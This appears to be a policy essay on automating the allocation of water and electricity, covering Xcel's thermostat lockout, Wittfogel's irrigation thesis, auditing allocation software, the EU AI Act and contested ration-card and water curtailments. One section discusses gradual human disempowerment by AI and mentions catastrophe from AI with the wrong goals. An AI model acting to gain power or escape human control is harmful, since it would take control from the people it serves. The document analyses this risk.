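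The chain of command carried out the order within about a day. Ann Willis of the environmental group American Rivers, who once worked for the Corps, was troubled that its officials did not feel free to delay the releases until someone could use the water. If officers under a direct order almost never refuse, replacing them with software removes less protection than the calculation with 20 officials suggests. The effective resistance came from local managers outside the chain of command, who knew how much water the channels could carry.

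### Locked thermostats in Colorado

Software makes it much cheaper to limit supply to selected users. On 30 August 2022, the utility Xcel Energy locked 22,000 Colorado customers out of their smart thermostats for several hours when an unexpected outage in Pueblo coincided with hot weather and heavy air conditioning use. One resident found his thermostat fixed at 78 or 79 degrees Fahrenheit, and some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*.

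The customers had joined a voluntary programme called AC Rewards, which paid them $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. They could normally override Xcel's adjustments, but the terms made an exception for rare system emergencies, according to Boston 25 News. Xcel had not previously used the exception in the programme's six years. KNSI (2022) puts enrolment at roughly 45,600, so the 22,000 people locked out were about half the participants. Boston 25 News gives 22,000 as the entire membership, probably by confusing the two figures.

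Customers had consented on paper, but not everyone understood the terms. Tony Talarico, who tried to adjust the thermostat in his partner's home, said he had not known that a lockout was possible. Leaving such a programme can also cost money. Xcel Energy (2019) told South Dakota's regulator that it would take back a $75 sign-up credit from anyone who left within 12 months, though the Colorado terms may have differed.

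More than 6,300 customers joined the Colorado programme in the first nine months of 2022, according to Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022). The update doesn't mention the lockout or give the number of customers who left, so the enrolment figure can't show whether the lockout damaged trust.

A technician visiting homes and adjusting 40 thermostats a day would need 550 working days to change 22,000. With remote control, a utility can change them all with one instruction. Xcel used remote control during a real shortage, and a fixed temperature is usually easier to bear than a blackout. Controlling homes individually would also let a utility exempt one with an oxygen machine.

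Automated allocation would let an operator punish someone quietly. A canal program could deliver 5 percent less water to a farmer who had criticised the authority, and the farmer might blame a leak. Defenders of automation can reply that a computer records its orders, whereas a gatekeeper who favours a cousin leaves no record. That is an advantage if somebody outside the authority can read the records.

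### Wittfogel and the politics of irrigation

Users depended on operators long before computers. A farmer below a dam gets no water while its gates stay shut, whether a person or a program closed them. Automation adds to this dependence when a district dismisses the staff who work its gates and loses the ability to schedule water itself. It can also reduce dependence, for example by letting a home with solar panels and a battery run without the grid for a few hours.

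In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the historian Karl Wittfogel argued that control of water had produced despotic states. *Canal irrigation and local social organization* (Hunt and Hunt, 1976) summarises his theory, which begins with dry land, a large source of water and the potential for large irrigation works. Before industrialisation, exploiting that potential took huge amounts of labour under central control. Wittfogel believed that the bureaucracies organising this labour came to dominate the economy, society and religion.

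Evidence from the first known states goes against this account. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2022) examines southern Iraq, where a river suddenly changed course around 2850 BCE. The land it abandoned needed canals, often longer than a single community could build alone. If rulers had founded states mainly to seize crops, they would have had little reason to choose land that had just lost its water.

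The researchers divided the region into squares of 5 by 5 kilometres and compared those that lost their river with those whose access to water stayed the same. Losing the river raised a square's chance of belonging to a state by 13 percentage points, when the average chance was 6 percent. Canals also became more common. Clay tablets and other records suggest that the new governments coordinated the work and settled disputes, while extended families did the digging. The king had no enforceable authority over individuals, so he had to work through the heads of those families.

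Allen and his colleagues show that irrigation could lead to a state that didn't begin as a despotism. They accept that many later states exploited their subjects, and that a government founded to coordinate canals could come to do the same.

Other places also fit Wittfogel's theory badly. Blattman's *The case against "oriental despotism"* quotes the historian J. G. Manning, who finds no causal link between irrigation control and authoritarian rule in ancient Egypt. On Bali, water temples coordinated irrigation among hundreds of farming communities, according to *SBE Nuggets*. But Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, challenges the anthropologist Stephen Lansing's view that temples and their priests managed the water on their own, which weakens Bali as evidence of self-government.

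Irrigation seems to have lasting political effects. Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017) found in *Irrigation and Autocracy* that countries whose farming depended on irrigation score about six points lower on a 21-point scale of democracy than countries with rain-fed farming. They used differences in geography and climate to separate the effect of irrigation from other causes, and found a similar pattern between regions of the same country. They argue that landowners in dry areas monopolised water and land, which made them strong enough to resist democracy. Irrigation dependence also predicts unequal landholding, which fits this explanation.

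In this account, private owners are as much a danger as a central bureaucracy. Breaking up a basin authority could therefore increase the danger if the largest farms gained its powers.

### If institutions need people less

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument about officials to whole societies. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI takes over the work, institutions lose a reason to serve people, even if nobody plans to take people's power away. Competition makes this hard to resist, because companies and states that keep people doing the work may fall behind those that don't.

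The paper compares such a future to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. A smaller example is an irrigation authority whose farmers pay 80 percent of its budget and clean the canals. If the authority treats them badly, they can stop doing both. If machines clean the canals and hydropower sales cover the budget, a farmers' strike does the authority very little harm. The farmers may still vote for its board, but they have lost their other means of pressure.

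Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people almost as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 to the film and television writers who bargained over AI. Jedlička also expects results to vary with institutions. The European Union's labour protections might soften job losses, for instance, while China's government can control how fast AI spreads.

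This is a good reason to doubt a single worldwide path to lost influence. It is a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed, since Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI surveillance could help a state stop protests before they grow.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that power would more likely pass to a few people than away from everyone. Humans would still own the capital and hold the top offices, and those at the top would have the motive and the means to keep control, as long as AI systems did what these people wanted. The essay offers a rough guess that all humans losing power while AI systems are under reliable control is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among a few or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It adds that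 a gradual change would leave time to respond.

For water and power, this objection changes the answer to who would gain control, but it gives users little reassurance. A farmer who can no longer influence the basin authority is in much the same position whether a minister or a program makes the decisions. The point about time is more reassuring, but if a region waits, its experienced staff may have retired and a supplier may own its only working schedule.

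Institutions also serve people for reasons other than needing them. Many governments pay pensions to citizens who no longer work, partly because those citizens vote and can go to court. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voting and legal rights developed in states that depended on their people, and that nobody has seen how well such rights last without that dependence. This makes their argument hard to test in advance.

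### Safeguards against concentrated control

Divided authority gave some protection in California. The state controlled the aqueducts, so the federal government could open two dams but couldn't send the water to Los Angeles by itself. A stricter rule could require a local water manager to agree before a dam releases stored water for any reason other than flood safety. This would delay releases, and whoever holds the veto could use it to demand favours. Nobody can approve every run of a market engine that works in five-minute cycles, so authority over its rules has to be divided instead. One body could propose a change to the priorities, and another would have to accept it.

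Public ownership of data and models helps an authority check its supplier's work or replace the supplier, but it achieves little if the authority employs nobody who understands the code. Public ownership also doesn't divide power, since a ministry that owns everything can still refuse to show it to anyone. A regulator can require outside checks, as New York does when it audits its utilities, and a university could hold a second copy of the model. Household meter readings need more protection because they can reveal when a home is empty.

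Exit terms limit what a supplier can demand. Suppose a rival company would charge the water authority 2 million dollars a year, and switching would cost 5 million for moving data, training staff and running both systems for a season. Over a five-year contract, the present supplier can charge up to

2 + 5/5 = 3 million dollars a year

before the authority would save money by leaving. If the contract obliges the supplier to hand over the data in a usable form and help with the move, switching might cost only 1 million, and the limit falls to 2.2 million. The supplier would also find it harder to put off a change such as the guarantee for district B. The authority has to negotiate these terms before it signs, while it still has a choice, and they are worth little if no rival exists. They also protect the authority more than the farmers.

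Seats for affected users give farmers a more direct voice. Two farmers on a board of nine can ask questions and warn their neighbours, but seven officials who vote together can outvote them. The farmers would have more power if certain changes, such as removing users' ability to override the system, needed their consent. How the board fills the seats also matters, because if large landowners take both, the board may hear much more about district A's orchards than about the small growers in district B.

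Kulveit and colleagues expect legal limits on AI's role to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get around such limits grows with their cost. A basin authority could test this by asking staff to run the gates by hand for one day each season. If managers keep cancelling the exercise to save money, the authority is probably losing its ability to work without its supplier.

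## Auditing an allocation system

An audit reconstructs how a system reached a decision and tests whether the system does what its operator claims. The auditor must be independent of the people who run or sell the system. The water authority's board had to accept its supplier's claim that a new rule would take six months, because nobody on the authority's staff could read the code. An audit would have given the board a second opinion.

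### What the operator has to keep

To replay a decision, an auditor needs everything that went into it, saved at the time.

| Record | Example from the basin | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Gauge readings, reservoir level, the districts' requests | A bad reading looks like a bad calculation |
| Forecast and its range | Mean of 100 units, 80 percent range of 74 to 126 | A biased forecast looks like bad luck |
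| Model version | The program and settings that ran in April | The replay uses newer software and may give another answer |
| Objective and constraints | 500 a unit in district A, 300 in B, and the city's 30 units first | Nobody can see which political choices the plan contains |
| Output | 50 units for A, 3 for B | Nobody can compare the orders with the deliveries |
| Human changes and reasons | Who moved water between districts, when and why | A sensible correction looks like a favour |

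The saved data must be the figures that the program used on the day, because agencies often correct river readings months later and a replay with corrected readings can produce a different plan. Some optimisers choose arbitrarily between equally good plans, and some learned controllers use random numbers, so the operator also has to save the number that starts the random sequence. If the operator sends a copy of each day's record to an outside body, the operator can't quietly rewrite the record after a complaint.

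### An audit of one season

Suppose the authority promises 83 units in April: 30 for the city, 50 for district A and 3 for district B. Only 78 arrive. In July the program redivides the 48 units left for farms, but the meters later show that A received 42 and B received 6.

The auditor runs July's saved data through July's version of the program and gets 48 units for A and none for B. The program therefore followed the approved rule, and a person changed the result. The log shows that an engineer moved 6 units to B and entered "operational needs" as the reason. By the authority's figures, the change reduced the total value of the allocation by 6 × 200 = 1,200. It actually raised the value by 2,400 if the water saved young fruit trees worth 900 a unit, but lowered it by 2,100 if the water went to annual crops worth 150 a unit. The auditor could have determined which if the engineer had added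 a sentence saying how the water would be used.

A successful replay shows only that the same inputs lead to the same plan. If a river gauge reads too low, the replay repeats the error. The auditor therefore has to check some of the inputs independently, for example by measuring the river with another instrument.

Next, the auditor scores the forecast. Its error was plus 22 units, which is within the 80 percent range. The authority expected to break its promise in one season out of five, so the auditor checks the past ten seasons. If the promise failed in six of them, the forecast is probably biased, because a correct forecast would produce six or more failures less than 1 percent of the time, assuming the seasons are independent.

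Ten seasons still provide little evidence. If the auditor raises an alarm after five or more failures, a correct forecast would set off a false alarm about 3 percent of the time. But if the climate had dried as in the earlier example, so that the promise failed in 54 percent of seasons, the auditor would miss the problem more than a quarter of the time. The auditor can get more evidence by running the forecasting model on earlier seasons, using only the data available at the time.

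Finally, the auditor divides the same 48 units under other rules.

| Rule | District A | District B | Value of farm water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise value (the approved rule) | 48 | 0 | 24,000 |
| Cut April's promises in proportion | 45.3 | 2.7 | 23,460 |
| Actual deliveries | 42 | 6 | 22,800 |
| Guarantee B 15 units, then maximise value | 33 | 15 | 21,000 |
| Equal water | 24 | 24 | 19,200 |

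Under the approved rule, A would have lost 4 percent of the water it was counting on, and B would have lost all of it. The auditor has no authority to decide whether that is fair, but can tell the board that B received 9 units fewer than it would have under the guarantee the board voted for in February. The auditor can also check the supplier's excuse against the change log. If the company rewrote a similar limit for the city in two weeks, the board has good reason to reject a six-month wait.

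### California's undocumented releases

An audit can fail because nobody recorded the reasons for decisions. This happened with Lake Oroville, the largest reservoir of California's State Water Project, where staff decided themselves how much water to release, using monthly planning documents and their own experience. The California State Auditor reviewed 14 months from the 2021 and 2022 water years. In nine of them, the Department of Water Resources released more water than its agreement to protect fish and wildlife required, and let more flow through the Delta to the ocean than Delta rules required.

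In October 2020, for example, the department released about 153,000 acre-feet, roughly twice the minimum under the agreement. The auditors accepted that the extra water may have been necessary to keep the Delta from becoming too salty, but they found no record of why the department had chosen that amount.

The monthly plans set out several options without recording which one the department chose. The only explanation given for some later changes was "Delta needs". In January 2021, releases exceeded the minimum by about 30 percent, and the department had no internal record of why. The manager who scheduled the releases could "piece together" some of the decisions from daily data, but not why the releases were so large. Some of the clearest explanations were in letters the department had to send the state's water regulator after missing a water quality or flow standard.

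The auditors also found what may be an outdated constraint. The department's monthly plans include the volume of water that has to flow through the Delta to meet quality standards. The manager said that staff were already using those volumes when she took the job in 2005, and that the volumes might come from standards no longer in effect. Finding this required asking where the volumes came from, because even a perfect replay would have used the same ones.

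The California State Auditor recommended that by May 2024 the department adopt procedures for recording its planned releases, the reasons for them, any departures from the plan and the alternatives it considered. It also recommended a written review of operations at least once a year.

The department replied that neither its regulators nor the 29 public agencies it supplies had complained about its records, and that non-experts might find the records confusing. It said more formal reviews would take money and staff from other work. Its director wrote that "no amount of paperwork will solve the challenges of climate change." The auditors answered that the records had been missing, not too complicated.

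The department is right that reviews take staff time, but a short explanation of each month's release would not take much. The lack of these explanations also weakens Governor Newsom's later point that the audit had found no unnecessary release, because the auditors could hardly have identified one without recorded reasons.

### What American regulators ask of utilities

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission decided to require utilities to report twice a year on how they use AI. The reports must state whether a system uses conventional machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due 60 days later, in mid-November. The inquiry covers gas, water and electric utilities, and *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026)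 describes it as an audit.

So far it is closer to an inventory. Utilities describe their own systems, and the announced requirements don't include replaying a decision. The News International mentions uses in inspections, outages and customer service, but not in deciding who gets power. Still, regulators can't audit a system they don't know about. Many utilities may not have a full list themselves, because AI often comes inside products they buy from suppliers, according to EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an opinion article in a trade magazine.

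Arizona started earlier, in March 2026, when its utility regulator told electric, gas and larger water companies to explain how they use AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. It also planned a workshop to discuss the answers. Forecasting and planning are closer to allocation than customer service is, so Arizona's answers may be more useful for finding systems that affect who gets what.

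Many utilities may be unable to pass a full audit. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, but it fits with regulators only now asking for lists. Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI, so utilities have a commercial reason to keep better records.

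At the federal level, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. EEPower reports that neither body has a rulebook for AI in grid operations, and it expects agreement on one to take years. A utility has to meet the general reliability standards whatever software it uses. But a reliable grid can divide power unfairly, so meeting those standards would not show whether a program had chosen fairly which homes to cut off in a shortage.

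EEPower proposes that every action that changes the state of the grid should be traceable to a human decision or a procedure that people have approved, and should be recorded in a complete log that nobody can alter. Australia's automatic dispatch could meet this test, since people approve its rules in advance.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than the United States by writing binding duties for some AI systems into law. The EU AI Act requires records and human oversight for AI uses it classes as high-risk, including use as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The duties for these components were to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

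In May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of these categories in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). As McCann FitzGerald explains, an AI system in this category is high-risk only if it meets three conditions. It must be a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm or damage. It must help run one of the listed services. And the organisation using it must be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU law. A system is therefore outside the category if the water company using it lacks that status.

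The narrow meaning of "safety component" excludes much of the software that divides resources. In the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance, an AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk, but a model that forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid is not, nor is one that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand. The Commission acknowledges that errors in an imbalance forecast could lead to poor dispatch decisions, affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply, but it considers the link between the model and any harm too indirect.

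The table applies the draft to several kinds of allocation system, assuming each uses AI and a critical entity runs it. The classifications, except the one for the demand forecast, are inferences from the Commission's examples.

| System | Likely high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast for the grid | No | The Commission lists it as excluded |
| Optimiser that divides water between farm districts | No | It pursues value and does not protect equipment or people from physical harm |
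| Program that buys the cheapest control energy | Probably not | It mainly reduces cost, though the energy it buys keeps the grid balanced |
| Tool that suggests how to relieve overloaded lines | Unclear | It gives advice, but on how to avoid damage |
| Controller that opens dam gates before a flood | Unclear | It prevents harm, but flood control may not count as water supply |
| Program that disconnects customers to prevent a grid collapse | Probably | It directly limits physical harm to the grid |

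Even the program that disconnects customers would count because it protects the grid, not because it chooses who loses power. A fixed timetable like South Africa's would fall outside the Act altogether because it isn't AI.

A narrow category spares utilities the cost of treating every forecast as a safety device, and other safeguards often catch a bad forecast before it hurts anyone. But forecasts and optimisers can cause serious losses without breaking any equipment. For example, the basin's optimiser can leave district B without water even when every canal and gate is working.

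The draft guidelines are also hard to apply to tools that advise people. In one example, software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. In another, similar software is not high-risk because it only informs the decision of an operator, who checks its findings. Yet under the general part of the guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's class, although it can help show that a task is minor enough for an exemption.

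Operators can't necessarily avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. If several AI components together materially influence a decision about an individual, the European Commission treats them as one system. A demand forecast that is exempt by itself could therefore become part of a high-risk system if a supplier builds it into a program that disconnects particular homes to protect the grid.

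### Water and farm support as public benefits

The EU AI Act has a separate high-risk category for software that decides whether people qualify for essential public assistance. This category doesn't require a link to physical safety, but it may still not cover the allocation systems that the infrastructure category misses. Recital 58, which explains the category's purpose, names health care, social security, social services and housing assistance, but not irrigation water, electricity supply or farm subsidies.

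One example in the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance is a program that divides a limited number of home-care hours among eligible people. A program that divides water among farms could use almost the same calculation, but home care is a form of public assistance, while irrigation water is usually an input to a business.

A program that decides which poor households get help with their electricity bills would probably count as high-risk, because it assesses whether people qualify for social assistance. A drought payment based on rainfall in a grid square probably would not, because it doesn't involve assessing individual farmers. A program that used farming families' incomes to decide who gets emergency support would be more likely to count as high-risk.

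Protection may also depend on the farm's legal form. The category covers systems that assess natural persons, meaning individuals, and the European Commission counts sole traders among them. It does not cover systems that assess only companies, so two neighbours could have different protection because one had registered the farm as a company. The rules also cover systems used on a public authority's behalf, so an authority can't avoid the category by hiring a private firm to run the software.

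The guidelines were still a draft in early September 2026. The consultation was first due to close on 23 June, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* later gave the date as 23 July. Even the final version won't bind courts. According to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

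A high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald. However, a system used by a public authority must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company could therefore avoid the duties indefinitely by keeping an old system, which gives it a reason to put off a redesign.

### Secrets, security and cost

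Suppliers may refuse to show an auditor their code because competitors could copy it. EEPower suggests that regulators need to know what a system does, what it has authority to decide, how well it has performed and what it did in each case, but not how the supplier built it. This compromise is reasonable for a demand forecast, but an auditor of an allocation system also needs the objective function and its weights, because they determine who gets too little in a shortage.

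An auditor can learn something about those weights without seeing the code. In the basin, the auditor could feed the program test cases in which the value of B's water rises step by step from 300. If the program maximises value, it should start to favour B once that value passes 500. If it switches only at 550, the program is giving A's water 10 percent more weight than the authority has announced. The auditor could also change only a farmer's name, which should not affect the result.

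Security is a better reason for secrecy than competition. A public log of grid constraints could show an attacker which lines are closest to overloading. EEPower points out that NERC's security standards already allow confidential filings and review by people with clearance. An allocation audit could work the same way, with the auditor publishing the conclusions and each group's share but withholding the sensitive data. Farmers would then have to trust the auditor, so it matters who appoints them. In California, a legislative committee, rather than the department that ran the reservoir, ordered the Oroville audit.

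Storing records is usually cheap, but checking them takes skilled people. An electricity market that recalculates every five minutes does 105,120 runs a year. If 1 percent are faulty, an auditor who replays 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty run. But if someone has interfered with only ten runs, the chance of including one of them is about 3 percent. Since random samples are good for finding common errors but likely to miss rare abuse, the auditor should also replay the runs that people changed by hand, those made during shortages, and those that users have complained about.

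### Models that change between audits

An audit can also go out of date. If a supplier retrains its model every month and an auditor tests only the current version once a year, the test covers the model behind about one month's decisions. For an auditor to test the other versions, the supplier has to keep every version it has used, along with the settings and data needed to run it. This may be impossible for a utility that rents a language model over the internet, because the model's developer can withdraw an old version. The utility can still save the model's inputs and outputs, but once a version is withdrawn, an auditor can't test how it would have responded to different inputs.

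EEPower recommends that utilities log each retraining as carefully as they log changes to the settings of the relays that protect their lines. Such a log records the change but not its effect on users. Before installing a new version, the basin's supplier could run the old and new versions on the past ten seasons and report each district's share under both. If District B's average share fell from 12 units to 7, the board could ask why before planting began.

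## Contesting an allocation

An audit might show district B's farmers that the program cut their share for a bad reason, but the audit would not get them any water. To contest an allocation, an affected user must be able to obtain the reasons for it, correct the data behind it, challenge the rule, and win a remedy in time for it to help. The records an auditor needs also help a user who appeals.

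A user can challenge a single decision or the method behind it. When the authority promises B only 3 units, B's fruit growers can argue that the program should have valued the 10 units for their young trees at 900 each, not 300. The authority can correct that figure without changing its rule. The growers could also argue that the authority shouldn't rank farms by the value of their crops at all. To win that argument, they have to show how the rule affects everyone in the basin, not just their own fields.

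### Why shared supplies are hard to appeal

If B's growers win the 7 extra units their trees need, district A gets 43 units instead of 50. B gains 6,300 and A loses 3,500, so the basin as a whole is better off, but A has good reason to object. A fair procedure would have to hear A too. Tax appeals differ in this respect, because a tax office can refund an overcharge with interest and no other taxpayer loses anything.

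Delay also matters more. Suppose the trees die after three weeks without water and an appeal takes eight weeks. If the growers win, their water arrives five weeks after the trees have died, and new trees take years to bear fruit. Malawi's government persuaded an insurer to correct its drought model, but only after spending months looking for other money to buy food.

Users may also be unable to see anyone else's share. If B's farmers know only that they will get 3 units, they can't tell whether the river is low, the rule favours A or somebody made a typing error. To find out, they need A's share and the value the program gave A's crops, which A's farmers may consider a business secret. An auditor could check that value in confidence.

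### Telangana's cancelled ration cards

In the Indian state of Telangana, poor households use ration cards to get subsidised food. The state cancelled about 1.9 million cards following directives from the central government in 2016 and gave the holders no hearing, according to the Supreme Court of India's *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022). Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* puts the number at 2.1 million. The state relied on an algorithm that used 17 parameters, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious*.

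News reports identify the software as Samagra Vedika, which combines records from several government databases to judge who qualifies for welfare. Amnesty International (2024) explains the technique behind it, called entity resolution, which means working out whether records in different databases belong to the same person. Names and addresses are often spelled differently across databases, so such programs typically score how similar two records are and treat them as belonging to one person if the score is high enough. A poor family can end up with a stranger's car on its record if the required score is too low, while the program misses people who do own cars if it is too high.

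A program can be accurate overall and still be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 households with ration cards own a car. The program finds 95 percent of the owners, but it also wrongly links 1 percent of the other households to a car. It flags 1,900 owners and 980 households that have no car. The program classifies almost 99 percent of all households correctly, but about a third of those it flags could lose their food by mistake.

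Maher Bee was refused subsidised food because the system wrongly listed her family as car owners, according to an investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center. Jayesh Ranjan, a senior state official, defended the system, saying that the earlier in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That is a good reason to use software to choose which households to check, but not to cancel a card before anyone has checked.

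Because the state cancelled first, the burden of proof fell on the households. A family has trouble proving it doesn't own a car, especially if nobody will say which car the program found. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes a similar problem in the state of Haryana, where a family database listed living people as dead.

The activist S. Q. Masood challenged the cancellations on behalf of all the cardholders. Telangana's High Court dismissed the case, saying that the pandemic lockdown had ended and it could no longer grant relief. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check every cancelled card in the field and to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay. It also told the state's top civil servant to explain what checks officials had made before cancelling the cards. The order shifted much of the burden back to the state, but it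 did not require the state to supply food while officials checked.

The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that, by July 2022, the state had wrongly denied food to more than 15,000 people. Officials could find errors only in the cases they had rechecked, so dividing that number by 1.9 million would not give the program's error rate.

Winning a case did not always bring food either. At least five women went to the High Court, which found in November 2023 that two of them were eligible, but those two still had to wait for the state to issue new cards. The state could have resumed their supplies without first settling a dispute between neighbours, because restoring a ration card takes much less from other users than moving water between districts.

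South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that the state later used the same technology to assess applications for new cards. In July 2025 the state launched a drive that issued more than 560,000 cards and, by its own account, ended an 11-year wait for thousands of families. But South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop illegal unified card plan* reports that in 2026 rights groups were still asking the state to carry out the Supreme Court's order and restore food to people it had wrongly excluded. They also wanted an audit of Samagra Vedika and a halt to its use until a law governs it.

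### A California ruling seven years late

In June 2015 California's State Water Resources Control Board, which administers water rights, sent notices telling some farms and towns to stop taking river water. A state appeal court ruled in September 2022 that the board had used the wrong legal power. The board had withdrawn the notices years earlier, but the court heard the case because the same dispute could arise in another drought and end before any court could rule on it.

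California's oldest rights to divert water date from before December 1914, when the state began to require permits. In a shortage, people who own land along a river generally come first and share the available water. Everyone else follows in order of seniority. In 2015 the state water board told holders of pre-1914 rights dating from 1903 or later that the rivers held too little water for them.

The board relied on a law that treats unauthorised diversions of water as trespass. The California Court of Appeal ruled in *California Water Curtailment Cases* (2022) that the board can use this law against someone who takes more than a pre-1914 right allows, or whose right has lapsed, but not against the holder of a valid pre-1914 right just because there isn't enough water for every right holder. The court did not consider whether the board had calculated the shortage correctly. It suggested that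 the board could have issued similar orders under an emergency regulation. A lower court had also found that the board should have offered a hearing before sending the notices, and the board did not appeal that finding.

Water users won some relief in 2015. A court in Sacramento objected to the wording that ordered them to stop pumping, and the board withdrew it 33 days after the June notices. But the board still warned that they could face penalties, so a district that kept pumping risked being penalized if it later lost its case.

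Byron-Bethany Irrigation District took that risk. It supplied about 160 growers and 15,000 residents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water board moves to dismiss record fine against irrigation district* (2016). The board's enforcement staff sought a fine of about $1.55 million for 13 days of pumping. They had to prove that no water was available under the district's right, which opened their model to cross-examination in March 2016.

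The model was a large spreadsheet that compared the rivers' natural flow with the amounts users said they needed. The State Water Resources Control Board's *Consideration of a Proposed Order Dismissing the Administrative Civil Liability Complaint* (2016) describes several faults:

- The staff relied on forecasts even though, by the time of the hearing, they had figures for what had actually happened.
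- They included demand on small tributaries that those streams could never have met, which made the shortage look worse.
- They counted 1,500 cubic feet per second of demand against the San Joaquin River's natural flow, although those users had probably received stored or imported water.

The staff who testified had built the spreadsheet but not designed it, and they couldn't explain some of its assumptions. The board dismissed the case in June 2016 but still considered the model indispensable for planning. That position is reasonable, because a forecast needs to be more reliable to justify fining a user than to justify warning thousands of them.

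### The method California used from 2021

When drought returned, the board published a revised method in May 2021 and wrote it into an emergency regulation that August. The calculation didn't depend on AI, and a senior official decided whom to cut off. The method compared forecasts of natural flow with demand in 20 smaller watersheds and then across the two main river basins. It removed demand that local streams couldn't meet, correcting one of the faults from 2015.

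Suppose a river carries 100 units of water. Riverside landowners need 30, the holder of a right from 1880 needs 40, and the holder of a right from 1905 needs 50. That leaves 30 units for the 1905 holder, who can keep pumping. But if the 1880 holder wrongly reports needing 70 units, nothing is left and the 1905 holder has to stop. The 1905 holder's own data are correct, so the only way to fix the error is to challenge the 1880 holder's report.

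This was a real weakness because the board's demand figures came mainly from users' own reports for 2018. Its staff looked for and corrected obvious errors, but the board did not systematically verify the figures. The State Water Resources Control Board's *Order WR 2022-0147-EXEC* (2022) says the first orders, in August 2021, went to about 6,600 holders of nearly 17,000 rights and claims. The orders halted diversions under most of those rights for the rest of the month.

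Several irrigation districts and the city of San Francisco asked the board to reconsider. Among other things, they disputed the demand data, the estimates of how long fresh water stays in the Delta, and the board's authority over the oldest rights. Many wanted a hearing where they could question the board's experts. The board refused, saying the regulation had approved the method and its reconsideration process covered only the orders. Users could therefore dispute whether an official had followed the method, but not whether the method was sound. They had been able to comment on the method since May, but had only six days to comment in writing on the draft regulation.

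The board's executive director rejected the petitions in May 2022, almost nine months after the first orders. State law sets a target of 90 days, after which users can go to court. The board had, however, considered the petitions' criticisms when it revised the method that April.

The 2022 court ruling made little difference to these newer orders. The board again restricted about 4,500 farms and senior rights holders that year and said the ruling did not affect its emergency powers, according to Ag Alert's *Irrigators with senior water rights prevail in court fight* (2022). Another appeal court had already upheld emergency restrictions from the previous drought, according to Legal Planet's *California Appellate Court Upholds Water Board's Broad Drought Response Authority*. In May 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of three companies' claims against the 2021 and 2022 restrictions but let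 a claim about endangered species continue, according to Aquafornia's *California water officials mostly cleared in drought-related water rights saga* (2024).

The board lifted its last orders under the method in April 2023, and the regulation expired that August. In another drought, the board could adopt a new regulation for a year at a time. The State Water Resources Control Board's *Water Unavailability Methodology for the Delta Watershed, 2021-2023* provides past versions of the spreadsheet and a test version of the program in the Python programming language, so an engineer can examine the method before the next shortage.

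### Remedies that work with a shared supply

The easiest remedy is to give people notice before a decision takes effect. If the basin authority published draft shares ten days early, B's growers could point out the wrong value before A's farmers had planted crops that needed the water. Telangana could have caught some errors by asking families whether they owned the cars attributed to them. But notice also gives people time to pump as much as they can before a cut, so the authority may have to limit pumping during the notice period.

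An authority can also keep supplying a user until it decides the user's appeal. It can't do this for every request, because B could appeal for all 50 units it wants and leave A with 3. It could instead supply only what prevents lasting damage, such as the 7 extra units for the trees, and deduct them from B's next allocation if the appeal fails. California similarly let households with no other source of water keep taking up to 55 gallons per person per day for basic needs after certifying that they met the conditions.

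With a reserve for successful appeals, the authority doesn't have to take back water it has already promised. Suppose ten growers each appeal for one unit, and each has a 30 percent chance of winning. If their cases are independent, a reserve of 5 units will cover every successful appeal in about 95 percent of seasons. On average, about 2 units will be left over. If that water is worth 500 a unit to A in spring but only half as much in July, the delay costs about 500 a season.

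The reserve works much less well when the appeals all allege the same error. If all ten growers say that the program undervalued young trees, they will probably win or lose together. In that case, there is a 30 percent chance that the authority will need 10 units and have only 5. A reserve is better suited to mistakes about individual users than to a faulty method.

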